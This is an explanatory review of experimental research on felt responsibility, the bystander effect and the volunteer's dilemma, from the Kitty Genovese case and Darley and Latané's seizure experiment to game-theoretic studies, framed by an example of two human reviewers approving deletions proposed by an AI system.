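# Experimental evidence on group size, shared roles and felt responsibility

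## What felt responsibility is and how experiments measure it

Felt responsibility is the degree to which a person feels answerable for an outcome. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether it shrinks when other people are present, when several people share a task, or when someone else gives the order. They have also tested whether people in those situations help less often, put in less effort, or do harm that they would have refused to do unprompted. The results are relevant to any arrangement in which several people guard against the same mistake, including human oversight of AI systems.

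Suppose a company lets an AI system maintain its databases but requires two human reviewers to approve every deletion. The system proposes to delete some old customer records. Ruth glances at the request, and she and Tom both approve it, each knowing that the other is looking at it too. The deleted records turn out to be the only copies. "How responsible is Ruth?" combines several questions that can have different answers.

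### Felt responsibility and its neighbours

Causal responsibility concerns how much Ruth's approval contributed to the loss of the records. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act. When a candidate wins 11–0, five voters must switch before any remaining vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1. The deletion needed approval from both Ruth and Tom, so either could have saved the records by refusing. Each therefore has a degree of 1, the same as if they had decided alone. If either approval had been enough, each would have had a degree of 1/2.

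Some theories of causation give a different answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) discusses two assassins who fire at one victim. On a counterfactual theory, each assassin may contribute more when both bullets are needed to kill, whereas on a theory that traces the transfer of energy, each may contribute more when either bullet would have been enough.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations she thought possible before she acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds live bullets. The marksman who fired it has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. If Ruth believes that Tom catches nine bad requests in ten, her blame for approving a bad one is also 1/10. This gives her a reasonable argument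 for checking less carefully, but the argument fails if Tom checks less carefully for the same reason. The definition can account for this by using what she should have believed, which may matter more than what she did believe.

Felt responsibility need not match any of these figures. For example, a marksman who fired a blank contributed nothing to the death but may still feel that he killed someone.

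A person is morally responsible for what she did if others can properly hold her to account for it, often by praising or blaming her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from causation with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but blame seems out of place. Feeling responsible can also differ from being morally responsible. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still think it strange if he felt no differently from a passer-by. Conversely, someone can knowingly approve a harmful deletion, and so be morally responsible for it, without feeling troubled.

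In everyday speech, "responsibility" can also mean a duty, as in "checking deletions was Ruth's responsibility", which is true whether or not anything went wrong. Experiments on helping mostly concern this sense, because the bystander has to decide whether she has a duty to deal with the emergency before there is any outcome to answer for.

Accountability involves an audience. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reviews research on people at work who expect that somebody will evaluate what they do, may demand an explanation, and can reward or punish them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock described accountability more briefly to the journalist Julie Beck as who must answer to whom, for what, and under what ground rules. Ruth's name is in the approval log, so she may expect questions from an auditor while thinking that the real fault lies with the system's developers.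 A person who finds a wallet in an empty street expects no questions but may still feel responsible for returning it. Some researchers treat responsibility as part of accountability and let people be their own audience, but the distinction still matters for reading experiments. Making participants identifiable changes their accountability, and may or may not change what they feel responsible for.

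The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes the fact that someone did something, the experience of having done it, and the judgment about who did it. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome, which follows damage to the frontal lobes, reach for objects with a hand whose movements feel involuntary to them, so they perform the action without the experience of having done it. A court's verdict is a judgment made by other people, and it can contradict the defendant's experience.

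*Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) reports a Brussels experiment in which felt responsibility did not match sense of agency. Volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent who pressed the keys, and a "victim" who received painful electric shocks. Afterwards, they rated their responsibility as commanders at 81.5% on average. But their scores on an indirect measure of agency were about the same when they gave orders as when they only watched the agent choose.

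### What experimenters measure

Behaviour, such as whether someone helped, how many shocks they gave or how quickly they moved, is usually the outcome of most interest, but it is a poor measure of felt responsibility because so much else affects it. Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022), in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, tested 144 students with at least one Rwandan parent, half in Rwanda and half in Belgium. An experimenter ordered each student over headphones to give another participant mildly painful shocks. The students in Belgium refused about 36% of the orders and the students in Rwanda about 4%, yet the two groups did not differ in how responsible they said they had felt. Someone who saw only the refusal rates could easily have inferred a large difference in felt responsibility.

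Decision speed is also hard to interpret as a measure of felt responsibility. In a simulated oversight task reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people with one permitted action decided faster than people with several and reported feeling less responsible. But people with only one option will decide quickly however responsible they feel.

Behaviour is better evidence of causal responsibility. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had students sort simulated factory items into intact and defective with the help of an automatic classifier. Douer and Meyer computed each student's share in the decisions as H(X|Y)/H(X), where H(X) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the student's choices and H(X|Y) is the unpredictability that remains once the classifier's output is known. The share ranges from 0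 for a student who always copies the classifier to 1 for one who ignores it. Students who were bad at the task and had a good classifier should have kept a share of about 12%, but they kept 46% and did worse than if they had always copied the classifier.

The most direct way to measure felt responsibility is to ask people about it, but the results depend heavily on the question. Douer and Meyer based their self-responsibility score on items about how far students had used the classifier and whether they could have done as well without it. Faas and colleagues asked about moral responsibility. Someone can reasonably say that they contributed little but are still answerable, so a low score on items like Douer and Meyer's is weak evidence about felt responsibility as defined here.

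Motives also affect people's answers. A person who has just done harm has a reason to play down her part, and a person who wants to look decent has a reason to play it up. Faas and colleagues made every action in the final round crash the drone, so that all participants had experienced at least one bad outcome, and gave out the questionnaire straight afterwards. This is a sensible design for a study of blame, but it measures responsibility when people are most tempted to make excuses. A low rating can also be accurate, since someone with only one available button did have less to do with the crash.

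Self-reports still have some value. In the study of Rwandan students, those who reported more responsibility had refused more orders, while the indirect measure of agency did not predict refusals. But the students gave their ratings at the end of the session, and having refused orders may make a person feel, or claim, more responsibility.

Researchers turned to indirect measures partly to get around these motives. The most common is temporal binding, the tendency to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Researchers interpret a longer judged gap as a weaker sense of agency. Participants have no obvious reason to distort an estimate in milliseconds, but many find the task hard. In the study of Rwandan students, Caspar and colleagues had to discard the interval data of 78 of the 144 participants because their estimates did not rise reliably with the true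 intervals. Even reliable estimates may measure something different from what people would report if asked. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012) found that indirect measures and self-reports showed different patterns even in a simple task where actions produced outcomes only some of the time.

Brain recordings need still more interpretation. The study of Rwandan students used scalp electrodes to record theta, a rhythm of roughly four to eight cycles per second, over the front and centre of the head. The researchers took strong theta after an order as a sign of attention to the order, and it was associated with fewer refusals. They took strong theta just before a key press as a sign of inner conflict, and it was associated with more refusals. Earlier research supports both interpretations, but they rely on the same rhythm from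 the same four electrodes, and inferring felt responsibility from either one takes a further step.

### What experimenters change

Studies cited together under "diluted responsibility" often changed different things. In a bystander experiment, the researcher adds people or leads the participant to believe that others are there. The participant can help just as well as before, but now somebody else could help instead. She can sometimes also see how the others are reacting, which she may use to judge whether there is an emergency. The bystander effect is the drop in one person's chance of helping under these conditions.

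Sharing a task or a decision changes what each person's own act achieves. If a group pools its effort, nobody can tell who slacked. If a group votes, each member's pivotality, or how far one person's choice decides the outcome, depends on the voting rule and the other votes. Ruth and Tom share a decision, but each also knows that someone else is looking, so their situation partly resembles a bystander experiment too, and results from one design don't automatically apply to them.

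In other experiments, one person acts but someone or something else does the choosing. The classic case is an order. Restricting a person's options is similar, but a person can disobey an order and can't press a button that the software has disabled. Faas and colleagues varied the number of options. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, and the system left them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. They could also reject every option, but rarely did. Felt responsibility fell only when a single action remained. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, which suggests that felt responsibility depended on having a choice at all, not on the number of options.

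Psychologists distinguish two explanations for the behaviour these designs study. Diffusion of responsibility is feeling less responsible because others share the duty or the act. Displacement of responsibility is treating an act as the responsibility of whoever ordered or authorised it. Both explain behaviour by a change in how responsible people feel, so an experiment that measured only behaviour cannot establish either.

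### Comparing and repeating studies

Helping rates, questionnaire percentages and gaps in milliseconds have different units, so researchers convert differences into effect sizes to compare them. The usual effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Hedges' g adds a correction for small samples. In the Brussels experiment, agents rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they followed orders, a d of 1.37. They judged the interval between key press and tone to be 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 milliseconds when they followed orders, a d of 0.73.

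The standardized effect size depends on which spread the difference is divided by. Caspar and colleagues planned that experiment around their 2016 experiment, in which the average judged interval rose from 367 to 426 milliseconds under orders. Dividing this rise by the spread of people's individual changes gives 0.63, the figure they used. Dividing it by the ordinary spread between people, about 125 milliseconds, gives 0.47. Both methods are legitimate, but a comparison that mixes them will mislead.

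A meta-analysis averages effect sizes over many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and estimates how much the effect varies from study to study. Flaws in those studies can distort the result, and the most important one here is publication bias. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, so the published average is too large. One warning sign is that small studies report bigger effects than large ones. Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on assumptions about unpublished results. Publication bias can also lead researchers to make later studies too small. Caspar and colleagues used the 2016 effect size of 0.63 to calculate that 29 participants would give them a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If the true effect were half as large, they would have needed roughly four times as many.

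A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible with new people, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method. The Brussels experiment falls between the two. It kept the comparison between free choice and orders, but a fellow volunteer gave the orders instead of an experimenter. Participants again judged intervals to be longer under orders, so the effect does not seem to depend on an experimenter giving them. If the intervals had not grown, the result would have been hard to interpret, since a fellow volunteer may simply carry less authority. A failed direct replication leaves less room for such explanations, so it counts more heavily against the original finding.

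## Why a person acts less when others are present

Psychologists began to study the bystander effect because of a murder in New York and a newspaper report about it that contained many errors.

### The murder of Kitty Genovese

Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley attacked and killed Kitty Genovese near her apartment in Kew Gardens, Queens. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article by Martin Gansberg about her neighbours. He wrote that 38 of them had watched for more than half an hour while the killer stabbed her in three attacks, and that nobody had telephoned the police until she was dead. Preachers, professors and commentators blamed the neighbours' reported inaction on moral decay, alienation and the dehumanising effect of cities. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) checked ten of the most popular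 undergraduate textbooks and found the story still appeared in all of them.

Manning and colleagues checked the story against the trial transcript and other legal documents, drawing on years of work by Joseph De May, a local historian and lawyer. During the first of two attacks, on the street, a neighbour named Robert Mozer shouted and Moseley ran off. Genovese got up and walked unsteadily round the corner of the building towards her entrance, out of sight of the people who had seen her. Moseley came back and attacked her again in a stairwell, where only one of the known witnesses could have seen him. She was still alive when the police arrived.

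There is also no evidence that 38 people watched. Five residents of the overlooking apartments testified at the trial. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, and none reported seeing the stabbing. One of the three, Irene Frost, said the pair were standing close together and not fighting, so she went back to bed. Some residents may have called the police early on. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time of the murder, swore in an affidavit that his father called the station after the first attack. But such accounts surfaced decades later, and Manning and colleagues do not treat them as conclusive.

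Some people probably did hear Kitty Genovese in trouble and do nothing, but nobody knows how many. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, write that it is unclear whether any neighbour heard the cries and failed to alert the authorities. Charles Skoller, the assistant district attorney at the time, said he had found only about half a dozen usable eyewitnesses but believed that many people had heard the screams, possibly more than 38. He also said the prosecution kept two witnesses out of court because their "horrible conduct" might have distracted the jury.

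Manning and colleagues stress that the later experiments do not depend on the story being true, but the correction affects which explanation the case seems to support. In the newspaper's account, the neighbours knew they were watching a murder and left it to one another to stop it, but those who testified had a brief view of a confusing scene, and after the shout they saw the woman get up and walk away.

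### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) worked from the newspaper account of the Kitty Genovese murder. They reasoned that each neighbour could tell from the lit windows that others were watching, but not what the others were doing. They designed an experiment to put students in the same position.

The participants were psychology students at New York University, most of them women. Each sat alone in a small room and put on headphones with a microphone. The experimenter explained over an intercom that the group would discuss the personal problems of college life, and that the separate rooms would spare them embarrassment. He also said he would not be listening, which removed the person most obviously in charge. Each student would speak for about two minutes at a time, with the other microphones off.

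Every other voice in the discussion was a recording. The first was a young man who said he was finding it hard to adjust to New York and then, with obvious embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. The participant spoke last. On his second turn, the young man began calmly, grew louder and less coherent, asked for help, choked and went quiet. Because only his microphone was on, the participant could not find out what anyone else was doing or talk it over with them. The researchers timed how long she took to leave her room and ended the session if she had not come out after six minutes. If she did come out, she would see an assistant sitting at the end of the hall.

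Some participants believed that they alone could hear the young man, and others believed that one or four more people could hear him too.

| Other bystanders | Participants | Reported by the end of the fit | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did. The groups were small. The 85% is 11 of 13 people, and the 31% is 4 of 13. The difference in reporting speed between participants who believed there was no other listener and those who believed there was one was not statistically significant, so the evidence comes mainly from those who believed there were four.

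Darley and Latané inferred that these participants felt less responsible from their delay in reporting, and reported no ratings of how responsible anyone had felt. In their abstract, they wrote that the presence of others reduced "feelings of personal responsibility" and slowed reporting. They gave a single p-value after both claims, but it comes from the analysis of speed.

The participants' own reports give the inference little support. After explaining the deception, the researchers gave participants a list of 15 thoughts and asked which had crossed their minds during the fit. Out of 65 people, 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, 20 had thought it must be a fake, and 18 hadn't known what to do. Neither the number nor the kind of thoughts differed significantly with group size. Participants who had believed that others were listening said they had been aware of this, but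 that it had not affected what they did.

These answers don't show that felt responsibility stayed the same either. As Darley and Latané pointed out, participants may have been ashamed to admit to some thoughts, and learning the truth may have blurred their memories. Reporting rates also differed so much that the other listeners must have influenced at least some participants, who evidently could not or would not say so. The self-reports may therefore be too unreliable to count against a fall in felt responsibility, but the experiment has no better measure of it.

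One side condition came closer to testing the idea of shared responsibility. Darley and Latané expected participants' sense of responsibility to depend on who the other bystanders were as well as how many there were. They told five women that the one other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. If people feel less responsible when somebody better qualified is present, these women should have been slower or less likely to report the seizure. All five reported it, at least as quickly as the women who heard an ordinary student. Five people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and Darley and Latané reasonably argued that medical skill was irrelevant because anybody can fetch an experimenter. Still, the result went against the second prediction they had derived from the idea of shared responsibility.

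The participants who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and when the experimenter came in they often asked whether the victim was all right or whether somebody was taking care of him. Darley and Latané thought that these people had never decided against helping, but were stuck between the guilt of doing nothing and the embarrassment of overreacting or ruining the study. That is plausible, but it does not fit well with the idea that they felt less responsible. Someone who asks whether the victim is being taken care of may feel just as responsible as a lone bystander, but have hoped that somebody else had already gone to help.

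### Four explanations

Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility explanation requires a bystander to believe that others share her duty, but not to see or hear them. They added that blame may also spread, since nobody is likely to single her out if five people failed to act. But expecting less blame is a change in accountability, not in felt responsibility. To support diffusion of responsibility in particular, an experiment would have to measure felt responsibility and show that it falls as the group grows and that this fall accounts for the drop in helping.

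In pluralistic ignorance, each person is unsure whether anything is wrong, sees the others staying calm, and concludes that all is well. The others are doing the same, so a whole group can wrongly conclude, without discussing it, that there is no emergency. This explanation applies only when the event is ambiguous and bystanders can observe one another. It can't explain the seizure result, because the intercom gave participants no way to observe how the others were reacting.

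Latané and Darley studied that situation in a second experiment, also published in 1968. Male students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while smoke came in through a wall vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported it within six minutes. When the student sat with two confederates, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing, only one student in ten reported it. When three ordinary students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups (38%). Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had not taken it for a fire. They thought it was steam, vapour from the air conditioning or smog, and two supposed it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

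Pluralistic ignorance would produce these explanations, but a student who had been too timid to get up might have given them too. The experiment is stronger evidence that the students were not leaving it to someone else to act. They could see that the two confederates were doing nothing, and they were breathing the smoke themselves. Relying on the others would have made little sense unless they had also concluded that there was no danger.

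Uncertainty can make even people who reason carefully less likely to act when others are present. In *Volunteer's Uncertainty Dilemma*, Friehe and Tabbach (2018) analysed a mathematical model in which potential helpers don't know whether a situation is risky, and each relies on a private signal and on how they expect the others to behave. They showed that everyone may fail to act even when no one would gain by leaving the work to others.

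People may hold back for fear of being judged, which psychologists call evaluation apprehension. They worry about looking foolish if they rush to help someone who doesn't need it, and more bystanders make a larger audience. This explanation, too, requires some doubt about the emergency, and it also requires that the others can find out who acted. One way to test it is to let people help unseen. The smoke experiment did not do this, so fear of looking foolish may account for part of its result. In the seizure experiment, the other listeners could not see a participant leave her room, and she met the same assistant however many listeners she believed there were. Embarrassment may have delayed everyone there, but it doesn't easily explain why participants who believed there were four other listeners took so much longer.

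In strategic waiting, a bystander knows that someone needs help, wants him to get it, and would help if she were alone, but she would rather someone else took on the burden. She need not be confused or embarrassed. Darley and Latané came close to this explanation when they suggested that a bystander may assume somebody else is already acting, which would make her own help redundant.

People often conflate strategic waiting with diffusion of responsibility. Barleben and O'Mahony, for example, define diffusion as people taking less responsibility because they assume that others will intervene. But a person can feel less responsible without assuming this. Suppose a second bystander is able to help but everybody knows she is unwilling. Someone who waits strategically should then act as if alone, while someone whose sense of duty shrinks because others share it may still feel only half responsible.

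Some findings don't distinguish between the explanations. Manning and colleagues mention an experiment by Darley, Teger and Lewis (1973) in which the bystander effect did not appear when bystanders could communicate. Communication lets people find out that others are worried too, which would remove pluralistic ignorance. It also lets them agree on who will help, which would end strategic waiting.

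### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Diekmann (1985) analysed strategic waiting as a game. In it, *n* people decide simultaneously, without talking, whether to act. If at least one person acts, everybody receives a benefit *b*, but each person who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, everybody gets nothing. For a bystander, *b* is how much she values the victim getting help, and *c* covers the effort, risk and embarrassment of helping.

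A person who is alone should always act, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero. In a group, each person does best if somebody else acts and worst if nobody does. The group would do well if exactly one person acted, but people who can't communicate have no way of choosing that person. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium in which everybody abstains with the same probability *q* and nobody could do better by behaving differently.

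Consider one member of the group. If she acts, she gets *b* − *c* for certain. If she abstains, she gets *b* unless all of the other *n* − 1 people abstain as well, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). Her expected payoff from abstaining is therefore *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If acting paid better than abstaining, everybody would act, and then each would do better to leave it to the rest. If abstaining paid better, nobody would act, and then each would do better to step in. So in equilibrium the two must be worth the same:

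*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1))

Subtracting both sides from *b* gives *c* = *b* × *q*^(*n*−1), and therefore

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

Suppose the cost of helping, *c*, is a fifth of the benefit, *b*, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2. A person alone never abstains. The probability that each person abstains is 0.20 in a group of two, 0.45 in a group of three and about 0.72 in a group of six. It rises because the chance that all the others abstain must equal *c*/*b* whatever the size of the group. If there is only one other person, he must abstain a fifth of the time, but if there are five, each must abstain far more often for the chance that all five do so to stay at a fifth.

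The person's chance of acting falls from 100% when alone to 28% in a group of six, even though she cares just as much about the victim and helping is just as burdensome. If she learned that the others had gone home, she would act at once. A fall in individual helping as the group grows is therefore not by itself evidence that people feel less responsible. Ruth and Tom, the two reviewers of database deletions, may face the same situation if each knows that one careful check is enough to stop a bad request.

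The seizure results roughly follow this pattern. With one, two or five bystanders, counting the participant, a cost ratio of 0.2 gives helping rates of 100%, 80% and 33%. The observed rates by the end of the seizure were 85%, 62% and 31%. But this is weak evidence, since nobody measured the costs and benefits, and one can choose the ratio to suit the data. Diffusion of responsibility would also produce a similar decline. Diekmann wrote that "diffusion of responsibility", as Darley and Latané had described it, often produces the outcome in which everybody loses, and some later economists and sociologists have used the phrase to mean strategic waiting rather than a feeling.

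In this equilibrium, nobody gains by waiting for someone else to act. Acting and abstaining are worth the same, so each person can expect *b* − *c*, which is what she would have got by always acting.

### Experiments on strategic waiting

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game for money in groups of 2 to 12. Each player received 1 if anybody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. Having a volunteer was therefore worth 0.8 to each player, so *c*/*b* was 0.25. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium implies, but not at exactly the equilibrium rates. The fitted rates below come from *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a reanalysis of the same data.

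| Group size | Chance of volunteering in equilibrium | Chance in a model fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% |

The fitted model, a quantal response equilibrium, allows for mistakes. Players usually pick the option that pays better, but they sometimes pick the other, more often when the two are worth nearly the same. Mistakes pull the rates of volunteering towards 50%, so people in large groups volunteer more than they would in an equilibrium without mistakes. In the experiment, this extra volunteering made larger groups less likely to end up with no volunteer, the opposite of what the equilibrium without mistakes implies.

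The formula's predictions are much less accurate for very large groups. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia played a single round in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros and the cost was either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of 3, close to the equilibrium rate of 29%. In groups of 15, 20% volunteered, compared with about 5% in equilibrium. With about 100 people, 21% volunteered, compared with less than 1% in equilibrium. At the higher cost, the rates from the smallest group size to the largest were 20%, 11%, 23% and 18%, with no steady decline. Raising the cost made people volunteer less in groups of 3, but had no clear effect in larger groups.

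Perhaps people treat 15 others and 100 others alike as "a lot". A more important reason may be that some people don't wait strategically. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) designed an experiment to find out how many people do wait strategically. They gave all but one member of a group a 10-dollar bonus. During a 30-second window, anyone with a bonus could offer to give up a small sum so that the remaining member would get nearly as much as the others. Only the first volunteer paid. Participants could offer at the first possible moment, at the last, in between, or never, and they did not learn whether anybody else had offered.

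Somebody who wants to be the one who helps should offer at once. Somebody who wants the person to get help, but would prefer someone else to give it, should wait until the last moment or take a chance on not offering. Bergstrom and colleagues estimated that, depending on the treatment, 15% to 36% of participants wanted to be the one who helped, and 15% to 38% were "last-resort" types, the substantial minority that the standard game describes. Another 17% to 42% would not help even when nobody else could. The rest offered at some time in between, which fits none of these motives well.

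Bergstrom and colleagues also varied whether everyone in the room would learn who had paid. When helping cost 1 dollar, publicity raised the estimated share of people eager to help from 22% to 36%, though with a fairly wide margin of error. When it cost 4 dollars, the share rose from 15% to 19%. If anything, an audience encouraged these people. This is consistent with the idea that fear of being judged inhibits bystanders, because everyone here knew that the recipient had missed out, and a volunteer ran no risk of looking foolish.

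*The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) is the most direct attempt to separate strategic waiting from diffusion of responsibility. It uses the timing of help to distinguish them. A person whose sense of responsibility has shrunk enough should never help, while a strategic waiter is still willing to help and should do so late.

In an experiment in Copenhagen, 80 participants played either "victims" or bystanders. A victim began each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander stepped in. Each bystander had 24 points and would lose 4 by helping. Each victim had one, two or four bystanders, who chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had acted. Participants used separate computers and could not communicate. The bystanders knew exactly what the victim was losing, so they didn't need to look at one another's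 reactions, which rules out pluralistic ignorance. They also had little reason to fear embarrassment.

| Bystanders | Helped immediately | Never helped | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | 25% | 5.6 seconds |
| Two | 18% | 29% | 9.5 seconds |
| Four | 11% | 35% | 11.0 seconds |

The averages count those who never helped as waiting for the full 20 seconds. When a second bystander was added, the share who helped immediately fell by 43 percentage points, while the share who never helped rose by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of those who no longer helped immediately were still willing to help later. Campos-Mercade concluded that they were hoping somebody else would help first. Victims received help more often when there were more bystanders, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. He attributes this mainly to the roughly 30% of bystanders who would never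 help, since a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people. Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019), in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, found a similar pattern when they asked people to share money with a stranger. Individuals gave less often when others could also give, but the recipients ended up better off.

Campos-Mercade's experiment shows that the bystander effect can occur without ambiguity and with hardly any audience, and strategic waiting is the most natural explanation of the delays. His case against diffusion of responsibility is weaker because it assumes that feeling less responsible would lead people never to help, rather than to help later. Someone who feels less responsible might also help more slowly, and Darley and Latané took slower reporting as a sign of reduced responsibility. The larger share of people who never helped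 in groups of four is compatible with either explanation. Campos-Mercade recorded waiting times but did not ask bystanders how responsible they felt.

One odd pattern in Campos-Mercade's data suggests that responsibility played some part. When others could help, some bystanders chose to step in only after 16 to 19 seconds, when they would give up 4 points to save the victim between 1 and 4. That makes little sense for someone weighing the victim's gain against their own loss. These same people helped either immediately or never when they were alone, so they seem to have understood the game. Campos-Mercade suggests that they did not want to see themselves as people who would never help, so they chose a moment so late that somebody else would almost certainly have acted first.

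## Whether a larger group gives less help

Most of the experiments described so far measured how likely one person was to help. But a man having a seizure mainly needs somebody to come soon, whoever it is. Each of five listeners may be less likely to help than a lone listener would be, but any of the five could come, so he could be better or worse off with the larger group.

### From one person's chance to the group's

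Let *p* be the individual helping rate, the chance that one given person in a group of *n* acts. Each person then fails to act with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, they all fail to act with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The group helping rate, the chance that at least one of them acts, is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Darley and Latané gave this formula in a footnote to their seizure experiment. They needed it because each "group" contained only one real participant. Applied to the reporting rates by the end of the fit, it gives these results:

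| Bystanders | Individual rate | Chance that nobody reports | Group rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| Two | 62% | 0.38² = 14% | 86% |
| Five | 31% | 0.69⁵ = 16% | 84% |

The individual rate fell by almost two-thirds, but the victim's chance of getting help hardly changed. That chance stayed so similar partly by luck, because the 31% represents only four people. If three had reported the seizure in time, the group rate for five bystanders would have been 73%, and if five had, it would have been 91%. The experiment therefore can't show that group size makes no difference to the victim.

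Darley and Latané's experiment suggests that a larger group would be slower to help. They calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, a victim had about a 50% chance of having been helped with one bystander and no chance with five. After the first minute, the chances were high whatever the size of the group. By the time the experimenters stopped waiting, 62% of the participants who believed four others were listening had come out to get help, which implies a chance above 99% that at least one person in a group of five would have done so.

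The same thing happened in Campos-Mercade's Copenhagen experiment, where bystanders chose how long to wait before giving up points. Applying the formula to his figures gives a 61% chance that somebody helped at once with one bystander, 33% with two and 37% with four. The chance that nobody ever helped was 25%, 8% and under 2% for the same group sizes. Whether a victim is better off with more bystanders therefore depends on how much a delay would harm them.

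The formula can also be rearranged to find how far individual helping must fall before a group becomes worse than one person. If a lone bystander helps with probability *P*, the break-even rate for each of *n* bystanders is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). In the seizure experiment, *P* was 85%, so the break-even rate for five bystanders is 32%, almost exactly the rate Darley and Latané observed. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, Fromell and colleagues give the example of a lone bystander who helps half the time. Three bystanders would leave the victim worse off only if each helped less than 21% of the time.

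In one experiment, seven people each decided whether to give money to the same recipient. When a random draw picked whose decision counted, so nobody could rely on the others, 44% gave. When one giver was enough to guarantee the recipient something, 33% gave. The difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The recipient was still more likely to get something in the second case. If seven people each give 33% of the time, the chance that at least one gives is about 94%, compared with 44% when a single random decision counted.

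The formula's weak point is that it assumes people decide independently. Two people who always copy each other are no more use than one, and the same would be true of two reviewers who always missed the same errors. Listeners in separate rooms cannot copy each other, but people in the same room can. In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had each kept independently to that rate, 98% of groups would have reported it, but only three of the eight groups did. Eight groups is a very small sample, but in this experiment groups whose members could see one another did worse than a single person.

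### The 1981 review and its correction

In 1981, Latané and Steve Nida reviewed the existing experiments. According to Barleben and O'Mahony, the review covered 56 comparisons and at least 6,000 people. In 48 of the comparisons, people who were alone helped more often than people in company. The overall helping rate was about 75% for people alone and under 53% for people with others.

Those figures are individual rates. Latané and Nida also estimated group rates and concluded that a victim was generally more likely to get help when there was only one witness. In *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, Stalder (2008) found that this conclusion depended on whether the bystanders could see or talk to one another, and partly on an arithmetic error.

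In studies where bystanders were apart but knew of each other, as in the seizure experiment, Latané and Nida had reported average helping rates of 89% for groups and 84% for lone people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stalder recalculated the figure for lone people as 82%. Latané and Nida had apparently added up 24 values and divided by 23, and Nida confirmed the correction. The corrected difference was significant, so groups had helped more often than individuals. In these studies, the victim's chance of help also tended to rise with group size, with a correlation of 0.34.

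Stalder's averages for each group size show how different the two settings were:

| Witnesses | Chance of help when they were apart | Chance of help in real groups who could see or talk to one another |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 61% |
| Two | 87% | 51% |
| Three | 91% | 49% |
| Four | 84% | no studies |
| Five | 93% | 58% |

Each average for three or more witnesses comes from only three to five results. The figure for one witness is 80%, not 82%, because the earlier calculation counted some one-witness conditions more than once.

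Among bystanders who could see or talk to one another, Stalder found almost no correlation between group size and the victim's chance of help. But when he compared all groups with all lone bystanders, as Latané and Nida had done, groups still helped less often. He favours the correlation because statisticians advise against collapsing a quantity such as group size into two categories. That is good general advice, but the right-hand column suggests a reason to hesitate here. The chance of help drops by ten points when a second witness arrives and then changes little. A correlation measures a steady trend and can easily miss a single drop. If the drop is real, the victim's chance of help depends mainly on whether a witness is alone, and the number of other witnesses matters little.

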